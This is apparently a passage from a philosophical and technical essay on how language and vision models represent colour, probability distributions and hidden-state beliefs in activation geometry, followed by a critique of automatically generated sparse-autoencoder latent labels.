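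Johnson observed that specifying a colour exactly takes three variables (hue, brightness and saturation), none of which can occur without the others. In 2006, the philosopher Eric Funkhouser built a general model on this observation. The determinates of a determinable differ along its *determination dimensions*, and a fully specific determinate has a value on each of them. In this model, colour corresponds to a three-dimensional space, a fully specific colour to a point, and red to a region that contains the smaller region for scarlet. Scarlet is more specific than red because it allows a narrower range of values on the same three dimensions.

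The idea that every colour has a particular hue, saturation and brightness is very influential, according to *Into the Rabbit Hole*, a chapter on why colours are philosophically difficult. Greys are an exception because they have no saturation and therefore no hue. Three-dimensional models of colour usually put the greys on a central axis from black to white, with the hues in circles around it.

A loop of hues is not enough to represent colour. Brown is roughly dark orange and pink is roughly pale red, so a network with only a loop would confuse brown with orange and pink with red. The loop would still represent hue, which is one determination dimension of colour. To represent colour as a whole, a single manifold would have to be a solid that varies in hue, saturation and lightness. The network could instead have a separate manifold for each, but it would then need some way to keep track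 of which three values belong to the same object.

### Colour geometry in models

Most studies compare a model's activations with CIELAB, a colour space whose three coordinates give lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB roughly matches how different they look to people, and a distance of about 2.3 is just noticeable.

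In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took the 18 most common names from data in which 51 people each named 330 colour chips. They put these names in sentences such as "the skirt is red" and recorded the activations for them in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the similarities between names in each model with the similarities between the corresponding colours in CIELAB. The rank correlation was at most 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, also reached 0.23, although Abdou and colleagues conclude that large models capture the arrangement of colours markedly better than simple word statistics do.

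They also fitted a linear map from activations to CIELAB coordinates. It explained more of the variance than a control with shuffled coordinates, by 76 percentage points for BERT and 78 for ELECTRA. But each chip's vector was an average of the vectors for the names people had given it. If 30 people called a chip green and 21 called it blue, its vector was 30/51 of the vector for "green" plus 21/51 of the vector for "blue". A linear map can recover these proportions from any 18 linearly independent vectors, even random ones, and one can tell a lot about a chip's colour from the proportions alone. The people who named the chips may therefore have supplied most of the structure. The simple baselines scored 70 to 72 points, which fits this explanation.

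In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on thousands of colour descriptions in several languages. They measured how well the similarities between activations match the similarities between colours in CIELAB, on a scale from 0 to 1. With samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers of five text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and the final layers scored between 0.08 and 0.17. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language rather than of colour perception.

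Even the best scores may depend a lot on wording. In three of the five models, the match was best at layer 0, which contains only the token embeddings. The researchers averaged over the tokens in each description, so "dark green" and "light green" are similar at layer 0 partly because both contain "green". In Llama, descriptions with a basic colour word scored 0.36, while the rest scored 0.09. We would expect such a gap if shared words produced much of the match.

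The models carry usable information about colour. Linear probes distinguished warm hues from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy in Mistral and 95.0 per cent in Llama. Loyola and colleagues argue that probes are most accurate in the layers that best match CIELAB, but only 15 of their 120 correlations between probe accuracy and CIELAB match were significant, and chance would produce about six at the usual threshold. The match score also combines all three dimensions of colour, so we cannot tell from a score of 0.25 whether hue or lightness is responsible.

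Two other studies found loops of hues. Modell and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-embedding model sentences containing colour names from an online survey. The names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. But they had first removed colours with low saturation or high brightness. If the model also represents saturation, the low-saturation colours might have filled the inside of the loop. The result is therefore evidence that the model arranges hues in a circle, but it doesn't show how the model represents saturation or brightness. Even for hue, Modell and colleagues considered it only weakly plausible that distances along the loop match distances on the colour wheel.

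In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed three vision language models images of shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel of HSV, a colour scheme common in computer graphics. The models' average activations for the hues formed a closed loop, with the greens bunched together. Savietto and colleagues take the bunching to mean that linguistic categories have warped the models' representation of colour.

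HSV is a poor standard for this claim, because equal steps around its wheel do not look equally different. For bright, fully saturated colours, moving 60 degrees around the wheel from yellowish green to bluish green changes the CIELAB hue angle by only about 20 degrees, while moving 60 degrees from red to yellow changes it by about 63. A model that spaced hues by how different they look to people would therefore also bunch the greens. A test for an effect of language would have to compare the loop with CIELAB instead.

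The same study has better evidence that the models use these activations. Savietto and colleagues took the part of an image's activations that pointed in the average direction for its colour, such as red, and turned it to the direction for another colour, such as blue. In 300 attempts per model on photographs, the three models named the new colour 85, 88 and 96 per cent of the time. The directions worked on photographs with many shades, even though they came from artificial images with one exact shade per colour. This doesn't show that the direction for blue represents blue in general, because the researchers only checked which colour the model named, and a direction for one exact shade of blue would also lead it to answer "blue".

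None of these studies shows a three-dimensional solid of colours inside a model. They also leave open what a point inside a loop of hues would represent. Moving inwards from red might give less saturated reds, with grey at the centre. The centre could instead represent "no colour" or "some colour or other", matching the "no day" and "some day or other" readings of the centre of the weekday ring. Comparing activations for "grey", for "coloured" and for text unrelated to colour could help separate these possibilities.

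### Prototypes and borderline shades

So far, we have treated red as a region in a space of colours without saying where the region ends. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors addressed this in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) by proposing that a word such as "red" covers a convex region, meaning that any colour between two reds is also red. One way to get such regions is to give each word a prototype, its most typical colour, and assign every other colour to the nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex.

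Suppose that hue runs along a line, with the prototype for red at 5 and the prototype for orange at 35. The boundary between red and orange is halfway between them, at 20. A hue of 19.9 is then red and a hue of 20.1 is orange, although nobody could see the difference. The word "red" doesn't seem to have such a sharp boundary.

Igor Douven and colleagues (2013) modified the model to allow for borderline cases. They let each prototype be an area instead of a point, because several shades may be equally typical of red. They then pick one point from each area, divide the space into cells around those points, and repeat this for every possible choice of points. A shade is clearly red if it falls in the red cell every time, and borderline if the result depends on which points are chosen.

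Suppose that the typical reds run from 0 to 10 and the typical oranges from 30 to 40. If we pick $r$ from the first area and $o$ from the second, the boundary is at

$$b = \frac{r+o}{2},$$

which can be anywhere from 15 to 25. Hues below 15 are clearly red, and those just above 25 are clearly orange. For a hue between 15 and 25, we can also calculate the share of choices that make it red, if all choices are equally likely.

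| Hue | Share of choices that make it red |
|---|---|
| 14 | 100% |
| 17 | 92% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 23 | 8% |
| 26 | 0% |

Decock and Douven later used this share as a measure of how red a shade is. One objection is that the borderline region has sharp edges, at 15 and 25, and people are no better at finding these than at finding a single boundary at 20. If the areas of typical shades have vague edges too, then so does the borderline region, but we still have to explain why the typical areas are vague.

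Prototypes also need care when one colour falls within another. Suppose we divide the whole line again for narrower words, with prototypes for scarlet at 12 and its neighbour tangerine at 32. The boundary between them is at 22. But red ends at 20 in the division with point prototypes, so a hue of 21 would be scarlet but not red, which is impossible. To keep scarlet inside red, we have to divide the red region itself rather than the whole line.

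### Unnamed, imprecise and vague

The example helps separate three situations that we might all describe as a colour with no exact name. In the first, an activation in a vision model represents a patch as having a hue of exactly 13.7. The patch is clearly red, but "red" also covers many other hues. English has no single word for 13.7, even though the activation's content is exact.

Another activation might represent the hue imprecisely, as between 10 and 14 or as about 12, two of the options considered for the number sense. This is less specific than 13.7, but every hue from 10 to 14 is clearly red, so imprecise content need not be a borderline case of red.

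Suppose an activation represents a hue of exactly 20. Its content is exact, and it may be unclear whether it represents red or orange only because our words are vague. The vagueness would be in the network only if the network had its own categories of red and orange, and its use of the activation left open which category applied.

Jessica Wilson's account of indeterminacy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, suggests two forms this might take. In her view, something can have a determinable without having a unique determinate of it, because there are either too many candidates or too few. An iridescent feather, for example, is coloured, but it is red from one angle and blue from another. Similarly, one later component of a network might treat an activation as red when naming the colour, while another treats it as orange when matching the colour to a fruit. Or later components might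 treat the activation as a colour without any of them treating it as red, orange or any other particular colour. That would be a form of "some colour or other" and would support the two-part reading.

We could test whether a model's boundary between red and orange is vague by steering its activations for an image from red to orange in small steps and asking it several different questions at each step. If every answer changed at the same hue, the model would have one sharp boundary, but if the answers changed at different hues, there might be no fact about where its red ends. Answering "red" half the time and "orange" half the time would not be enough to show vagueness, because the model might only have learned how often people use each word for that shade.

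### Tokens as cells

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, extends the idea of cells from colours to everything a language model represents. At a point $h$ in the final layer, every token $t$ has a score $\ell_t(h)$, and the model considers the token with the highest score the most likely to come next. The cell for a token is the set of points where its score is highest:

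$$R_t = \{h : \ell_t(h) \ge \ell_{t'}(h) \text{ for every token } t'\}.$$

If all token vectors have equal length and two other simplifying assumptions hold, each point belongs to the token whose vector is nearest. The tokens then work like Gärdenfors's prototypes. Mabrok calls the difference between a point's two highest scores its *margin*. The *expressibility gap* is the set of points whose margin is below some threshold. He argues that when the model's state is in this region, the vocabulary cannot express it with confidence. He concludes that language is only a coarse division of a richer space of meanings.

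A small margin between two words' scores is weak evidence that no word fits, however, because the scores are predictions of the next token. After "She painted the door", a model might give "red" and "blue" almost equal scores without representing a colour between them. "Big" and "large" might also have nearly equal scores when either word would fit.

Mabrok proves that, for small thresholds, the gap grows in proportion to the threshold, and reports that this held in six models. We learn little about meaning from this, because we would expect the same of almost any continuous quantity that can come close to zero. For example, if 1 per cent of points have a margin below 0.1, about 2 per cent will usually have one below 0.2.

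Mabrok also derives a limit on how well tokens can cover the space. With $N$ tokens and $k$ dimensions, the average squared distance from a point to its token can fall no faster than $N^{-2/k}$. Halving it takes about 33 million times as many tokens in 50 dimensions, but only about 2.8 times as many in a three-dimensional colour space. If the model's states fill a continuous space, as he assumes, single tokens would be very coarse. But people also combine words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion sequences of two. A phrase such as "red, but slightly towards orange" can pick out a much narrower range than "red".

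The cells aren't nested either. Apart from ties, each point is in only one token's cell, so a point in the cell for "scarlet" is outside the cell for "red", even though everything scarlet is red. The cells can represent which word is most likely to come next, but not how a specific colour falls under a more general one.

The proposal supports at most the claim that activations can have exact contents that no single token names. It does not show vagueness in the network, because the boundaries between cells are sharp and the gap is only a strip around them whose width depends on the threshold we choose. It also does not show that our colour words are vague, because they could just be coarse, like a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees. To show that the words are vague, we need evidence about how people use them, such as whether they hesitate over the same colour chip or give it different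 names on different days.

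## Estimates of a mean and a spread: points that represent uncertainty

A colour on the border between red and orange can have an exact hue, so the representation behind a vague word can be precise. Similarly, when a model's predictions are spread over many values, its activation may represent one value imprecisely, or it may represent the spread itself. Experiments with inputs from known random processes help distinguish these cases, because the experimenter knows how uncertain the model should be.

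### A surface for means and spreads

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, lists of whole numbers such as "533, 460, 689, 432". They drew the numbers from a normal distribution and kept them between 0 and 999, because the model has a single token for each number in that range. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the standard deviation is 100, a histogram of 100 numbers is ragged, but the model's probabilities formed a fairly smooth bell curve. Sarfati and colleagues infer that the model is biased towards normal distributions.

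They recorded the activation at the comma before each new number. Varying the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100 produced one curve in activation space. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 produced another, roughly at right angles to the first, and both curves bend considerably. A probe choosing among nine means was 87 per cent accurate at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. But a probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 was less accurate on pairs farther along the curve, so no single direction tracks the mean along the whole curve.

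The mean and the spread of the predictions can also change at different speeds. When the researchers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean soon settled on the new value. The spread widened and took about 300 numbers to recover. An ideal observer who assumed that all the numbers came from one fixed normal distribution would have adapted much more slowly. After 300 new numbers, its predicted mean would have been only

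$$\frac{1000\times 300 + 300\times 700}{1300} \approx 392,$$

with a standard deviation of about 196. With repeated switches Llama adapted faster, so it may have picked up the fact that the source changes.

### Steering the mean

Sarfati and colleagues next tried to move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. The usual method adds half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moved the mean to 500 but made the predictions much wider than intended. Steering along the curve for the mean kept the predictions close to the right shape. Another method, which combines probes for neighbouring means, also kept the spread roughly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500.

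The researchers attribute the widening to curvature, but that does not explain why the predictions became wider rather than narrower. At the last layer, the model rescales an activation and applies a linear map to get its scores for the next token, so averaging two activations roughly averages two sets of log-probabilities. With exact normal distributions, this would have done no harm. Leaving out a constant, the average is

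$$\frac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{(x-300)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} - \frac{(x-700)^2}{2\cdot 100^2}\right] = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} - 2,$$

which describes a normal curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The rescaling would, if anything, make this curve narrower. The likely cause is therefore that the model's probabilities fall more slowly than a normal curve's far from the mean, which would leave the halfway prediction too flat. In that case the extra width is a side effect of the edit and doesn't mean that the model has moved to a state that normally represents a wider spread.

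The curves for the mean and the spread also fail to combine by addition. Starting from the average activation $c(500, 100)$, the researchers added the change $u(\mu)$ for a new mean and the change $v(\sigma)$ for a new standard deviation:

$$c(\mu,\sigma) \approx c(500,100) + u(\mu) + v(\sigma).$$

The results did not match the true average activations, which suggests that the mean and standard deviation interact. The formula for a normal curve gives a reason to expect this, because its logarithm contains the term $x\mu/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Raising the mean from 500 to 600 changes $\mu/\sigma^2$ by 0.01 if the standard deviation is 100, but by 0.04 if it is 50. Adding the smaller change to a state with a standard deviation of 50 would move its mean only from 500 to 525.

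The mean and the spread are two respects in which one thing varies, like hue and saturation, so they belong together on a single two-dimensional manifold. This differs from the case of colour and day of the week, whose points are simply added together.

### Beliefs about three hidden states

A distribution over a few possibilities is a list of probabilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use, on sequences from a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits tokens that give partial evidence about them.

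Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the token that goes with its new state with probability 0.85, and each other token with probability 0.075. If $\eta$ lists an observer's probabilities for the three states, then after a token $x$ they should become

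$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An observer who starts with no information updates as follows.

| Tokens so far | State 1 (usually A) | State 2 (usually B) | State 3 (usually C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
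| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Each row is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Over many sequences, these points form a fractal. The transformer was trained only on tokens, without access to the hidden states. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct probabilities and found the same fractal in a plane of activation space. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which activations, the fitted points collapsed to the centre.

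Large models do something similar with processes that appear only in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the correct probabilities with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the represented probabilities with others, the models' predictions moved towards what the new probabilities implied. Inserting random probabilities did not have this effect.

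Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on two processes that influence each other. Unlike Llama's mean and spread, the networks' probabilities for the two processes were in separate subspaces, and the researchers could change one set at a time. These changes closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original predictions and the ideal new ones. Partial changes produced intermediate predictions, although some other processes were harder to steer this way.

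The evidence from natural text is more limited. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text that depended on a hidden variable with eight states, and the model represented a noisier version of the ideal observer's probabilities. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for similar structures without planting a variable, and found 13 promising groups of latents. But latents that tile part of activation space can also fill out a triangle without representing probabilities. To rule this out, Levinson checked whether the position inside the shape predicted more than any single latent did. It clearly did near the corners in three groups and in the interior in four.

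### A wide spread is not a vague content

Suppose an activation leads a model to predict numbers scattered around 500. The activation might represent exactly 500, but noisily, because prompts that should lead to the same state lead to slightly different ones. It might represent an imprecise value, such as "about 500", in one of the ways considered for the number sense. Or it might represent a precise distribution, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

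If a point represents a distribution, then spread is a determinable in its own right, with determinates such as a standard deviation of 20 or 200. These exclude one another and are ordered, as lengths are. A standard deviation of 200 is larger than one of 20 but just as definite. The content would be imprecise only if it left the standard deviation open, for instance as somewhere between 80 and 120, and vague only if there were borderline cases of having that spread. Likewise, the centre of the Mess3 triangle represents a probability of exactly one third for each state. This is more specific than "some state or other", which assigns no probabilities.

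The spread could represent variability in the numbers, uncertainty about their mean, or both. In Llama's task, a standard deviation of 100 describes the numbers in the list. After 1,000 of them, an ideal observer would know their mean to within about $100/\sqrt{1000} \approx 3$. The activation might therefore have the same content as a statistician's report that confidently describes a wide distribution. We can hardly distinguish these possibilities from the width of the output, because uncertainty about the mean adds little to it. After $n$ numbers, the standard deviation for the next number is $100\sqrt{1+1/n}$, or 100.5 when $n$ is 100. The extra width just after the switch from 300 to 700 is better evidence of uncertainty about the source, since the numbers themselves had not become more variable.

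### Noise in the vehicle

Neuroscientists face the same question about brains. According to Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs, not of the world. Noise in the brain increases how uncertain an observer should be, but the observer may not account for all of it. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports one such case in human hearing.

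On some proposals, different aspects of neural activity encode an estimate and its uncertainty. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, suggest that the average strength of responses in the visual cortex encodes a feature, while variation between neurons in how strongly they amplify their input encodes uncertainty about it. On this view, the variation could itself be a representational vehicle, with uncertainty as its content.

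Walker and colleagues recommend holding the stimulus fixed, so that signals of uncertainty cannot merely reflect something like low contrast in the image. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* reports an experiment of this kind, in which the uncertainty that researchers decoded from people's visual cortex still predicted how variable their judgements were. The image cannot explain this, but noisier activity would make judgements more variable even if nothing in the brain represented the noise. The same problem affects one result about the number sense. In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, researchers decoded a distribution over numbers from brain activity, and its width correlated with the decoder's own error (0.33), as we would expect from noise alone.

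Tasks in which the best response depends on uncertainty provide stronger evidence. In Mess3, for example, suppose we change the probabilities a network assigns to the three states from (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). State 1 remains the best guess, but the probability that the next token is A should drop from 0.67 to 0.51. If the next token is B, the probability of state 2 should rise to 0.76, instead of the 0.59 it would reach without the change. A network that stored only its best guess would respond to B the same way in both cases.

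Running the same prompt again in an artificial network normally produces the same activation, so experimenters can make this change without trial-to-trial noise. The published interventions cover only parts of the test. Sarfati and colleagues steered the mean but not the spread, and they edited activations along the curve at the last layer, where no later layer could use the edits. Ehrlich and colleagues showed that intermediate beliefs have intermediate effects on the next prediction, but they did not show how changing a belief affects the response to later evidence.

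*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) comes closer on that last point. In tasks where a model had to track a state over several moves, the researchers wrote a state into its activations. That state affected later steps, and the model updated it by the rules of the task. However, these were definite states, not degrees of confidence.

A network can also have components that change its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in GPT-2 small that strongly affects the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over tokens. Fixing the neuron's activation reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent on repeated text. But the neuron affects token predictions in general, so this finding doesn't show that the model represents its uncertainty about a particular quantity.

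There is also evidence against a causal role for some representations of uncertainty. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found directions in several language models that tracked how uncertain an ideal observer would be about a label after seeing a few examples. The rank correlation was about 0.7 in Pythia-410M, a small model, and 0.79 in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.03 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing such a direction from Pythia disrupted the arrangement of its activations but did not comparably reduce how well its predictions tracked the evidence. The direction, which the researchers call a "privileged readout of uncertainty", may therefore reflect uncertainty without controlling the predictions. But each intervention affected only one layer, so Pythia could also have represented the same information elsewhere.

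### "It merely predicts tokens"

A sceptic might say that "the model is uncertain" is only an observer's interpretation. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and its activation has to determine them. If the probabilities are spread out, we can call the model uncertain, but the activation need not represent uncertainty about anything.

This objection is hard to answer for Llama's surface, because the mean and standard deviation describe the model's output, and activations near the output have to reflect them. It also applies to Mess3. Balcells and colleagues point out that a linear map recovers the probabilities of the hidden states from the next-token probabilities, so no linear probe could show which of the two the model represents.

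The best reply uses processes in which different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. After "01", an observer knows that the next digit is the random one, equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "10", the observer doesn't know whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit, and the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after that is always 0 in the first case, but is 1 three quarters of the time in the second. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference.

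Shai and colleagues tested the idea on another process, in which every third digit depends on the two random digits before it. Distances between the network's fitted activations matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but distances between next-token probabilities with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. This comparison favours beliefs because the researchers had fitted the activations to them. The successful fit is still significant because it failed for each layer alone and worked only when they combined all the layers. Balcells and colleagues made a fairer comparison in large models. For two families of processes, activations predicted the correct beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did.

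The sceptic can answer that these beliefs are still only about tokens, including later ones. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, as Shai and colleagues note, so the activations alone may not determine which hidden states the probabilities are about. I think we should concede this. The content may be a distribution over possible continuations, with "state 1" and "state 2" as our names for parts of it. That would still be a represented distribution, and its spread would matter if it affected how the model responded to new evidence.

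Balcells and colleagues have begun to test this. They changed a model's beliefs in directions that left the correct next-token probabilities unchanged, and could still decode the new beliefs in later layers. They do not know whether the change affects predictions beyond the current token. If it does, describing the activation as a next-token prediction would leave out part of what the model uses it for.

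## Automatic labels: what one description per latent leaves out

Most people who use a sparse autoencoder read short descriptions of its latents, such as "plural nouns" or "the 1980s", and never look at the shapes the latents cover. Because a dictionary can have millions of latents, language models write most of these descriptions, one latent at a time. When several latents together cover a range, their descriptions may leave out the range itself. How serious this is depends on how researchers produce the descriptions and what they infer from them.

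### From activations to a sentence

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run a model on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they choose 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the latent is active, and list how strongly it is active on each. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a short description. Finally, a language model tries to predict from the description alone where the latent is active in other excerpts.

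There are several ways to score these predictions. In *detection*, the scoring model predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in an excerpt. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts on which the latent was active, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 on which it was inactive. The median scores were 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both.

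The choice of excerpts greatly affects the description and its detection score. For one latent, the excerpts with the strongest activations led to a description of buffers as things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which scored 0.93. For a food-related latent, the strongest excerpts gave the higher score, 0.89 against 0.54.

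Later researchers have changed individual steps. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several descriptions of a latent, tests them and revises them. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates a description directly from a latent's direction, without collecting excerpts for it. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scoring model predicts how strongly each document activates the latent, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true strengths. All three methods still describe each latent separately.

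### A latent for the 1980s

Bhalla and colleagues found latents that carry information about the decade. As a hypothetical example, suppose a latent is active on the years from 1980 to 1989, most strongly on 1985. A language model might describe it as "four-digit years" or "the 1980s".

Paulo and colleagues tell the model to be concise, to summarise patterns instead of giving examples of tokens, and not to list alternatives. These instructions favour general descriptions. One example in their scoring prompts pairs the description "Sentences containing digits forming a four-digit year" with three excerpts in which every year is 2012 or 2013. The narrower description "the years 2012 and 2013" would also fit those excerpts.

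Detection scoring hardly penalises the broader label. Suppose the test uses 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts, and 5 of the inactive ones mention a year outside the 1980s. With the label "four-digit years", an ideal scoring model would classify all the active excerpts and 95 of the inactive ones correctly, an accuracy of 97.5 per cent. With "the 1980s", it would classify all 200 correctly. But if all the inactive excerpts mentioned years from other decades, the broader label's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent.

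Another way to show that a label is too broad is to write new texts that fit it and check whether they activate the latent. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, described as responding to web development instructions. Texts generated from this description never activated the latent, which responded to material about the programming language Dart. Similarly, texts written to fit "four-digit years" might mostly mention recent years and rarely activate the 1980s latent.

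The label "the 1980s" would pass both tests. It omits the peak at 1985, but predicting the strength of activations would reveal that. It also omits how the latent relates to the latents for other decades, which these scores could not reveal. If a second model arranged the decades in a random order in activation space, but its autoencoder's latents were active on the same texts, every label would get the same detection and fuzzing scores in both models, even though only the first keeps the decades in order.

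Some ranges are hard to label even roughly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found a latent that is active from about 35 to 55 characters after a line break. The tokens that activate it may have nothing in common except their position, so the model writing the description would have to see the line breaks and count characters from them. *FADE* (2025) reports that a dataset used for automatic labelling omitted some concepts, including new lines, which left gaps in the descriptions.

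### Unstable scores and shared labels

A label's score also depends on choices unrelated to the latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of excerpts, the model that wrote the descriptions and their wording. In the two language models they studied, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did.

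Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested, but when only the random draw changed, consistent differences between latents accounted for just 18 per cent of the variance in detection scores in one model and 7 per cent in the other. These percentages would also be low if all the latents were about equally easy to describe, so they don't show that the labels are bad. They do show that one score from one draw is weak evidence about any particular label.

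A label can also score well and still fit other latents equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled latents. They shared only 235 different labels, and 101 of the latents were called "plural nouns". This repetition is less of a problem than it looks, because those 101 came from 18 layers of two models, and some may carry the same information at successive layers.

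Shared labels are a greater problem when latents represent values within the same range. If 20 latents are all labeled "four-digit years", the labels give the determinable but not which determinate each latent represents. The label "the 1980s" specifies a determinate, but readers have to infer the determinable from it.

McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to detect labels that are too general. The score measures whether a latent's description helps a scoring model distinguish texts that activate that latent but not a similar one from texts that do the reverse. The label "four-digit years" would do no better than chance at separating years in the 1980s from years in the 1990s.

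However, McCann selects similar latents by how often they are active on the same texts. Latents that divide a range without overlapping may rarely be active together, so this method could miss the relevant neighbours. When Bhalla and colleagues search for manifolds, they also look for latents that tend to exclude one another, which suggests a remedy.

### The argument against separate labels

Better excerpts and scores could fix labels that are too broad. A more basic objection applies even to accurate labels. It concerns label-per-unit attribution, the practice of treating a standalone description of each latent as its content.

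1. A latent that covers part of a range gets its content from its place in that range.
2. The boundaries of that part depend on the size of the dictionary.
3. Therefore, a self-standing label misstates what the latent represents.

The first premise is most plausible where the model itself uses the order of the values in the range. Haiku does this when it compares the character count with the line width. But Llama 3.1's calendar arithmetic does not seem to need the order of the months. Steering on years shows that a position on the curve affects the model's answer, but it does not show that later layers use the distances between positions.

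The second premise also holds only for some ranges. The divisions of Haiku's character count, unlike the cuts on an evenly covered circle, were much the same in dictionaries of three sizes. Michaud and colleagues also found that extra latents soon stop helping on some manifolds.

Boundaries can also differ between dictionaries of the same kind. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares latents from autoencoders with different random seeds. In one pair, both latents had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens, so they would probably get similar labels. On documents about families, the second latent accounted for almost all of the first's weighted activity, but the first accounted for only about 55 per cent of the second's. Similar labels can therefore hide a difference in what two latents cover.

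Even if both premises were true of every range, the conclusion would not follow, because the facts that give a state its content need not be part of that content. A rule for the whole scale determines what each thermometer reading represents, yet "21 °C" correctly describes what one reading represents. Similarly, "the 1980s" could correctly describe the latent's content even if that content depended on the latent's neighbours.

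A label can be accurate even when the boundaries between latents change from one dictionary to another. If a larger dictionary splits the 1980s into two halves, the labels in both dictionaries can still be correct. But it would be a mistake to infer from the first dictionary that the model has a separate category for the 1980s. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that labels for parts of a range are incomplete and can mislead people about how the model divides that range.

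Bhalla and colleagues make the stronger claim that inspecting directions in isolation will either recover no meaning or suggest a spurious one. This seems too strong for a latent that responds to one decade, since the label "the 1980s" is quite informative. The claim is more convincing for latents that respond to parts of several ranges at once.

### The atomist's replies

An atomist, in the sense used here, thinks we can describe a network well by describing its units one at a time. The atomist's first reply is that "Tuesday" already implies a weekday, and that anyone who reads the seven labels from "Monday" to "Sunday" can recognise the dimension and put the days in order.

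This is a good defence of labels as information for human readers. But readers supply the order of the days from their own knowledge, and would do so even if the model stored the days in no particular order. They also need to know the dimension already, since few people could recognise a range from labels such as "35 to 55" and "45 to 65" alone. The atomist can easily add "characters since the last line break" to each label, but the label then refers to the range instead of standing alone.

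Another reply is that a local detector may have its own causal role. The sharp steps between weekdays in later layers give this some support. If the model itself separates the days in this way, their labels describe divisions in the model and not only ones introduced by an autoencoder.

We could test the reply for the 1980s latent by removing the latent's contribution and seeing how the model's answers change. If removing other decade latents had corresponding effects on answers about their decades, one description could cover them all. An effect with no counterpart in other decades would justify a separate description. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that needs such a description, although it isn't known to belong to a range. The inputs that activate it have no simple pattern, but it makes the model produce words related to reputation.

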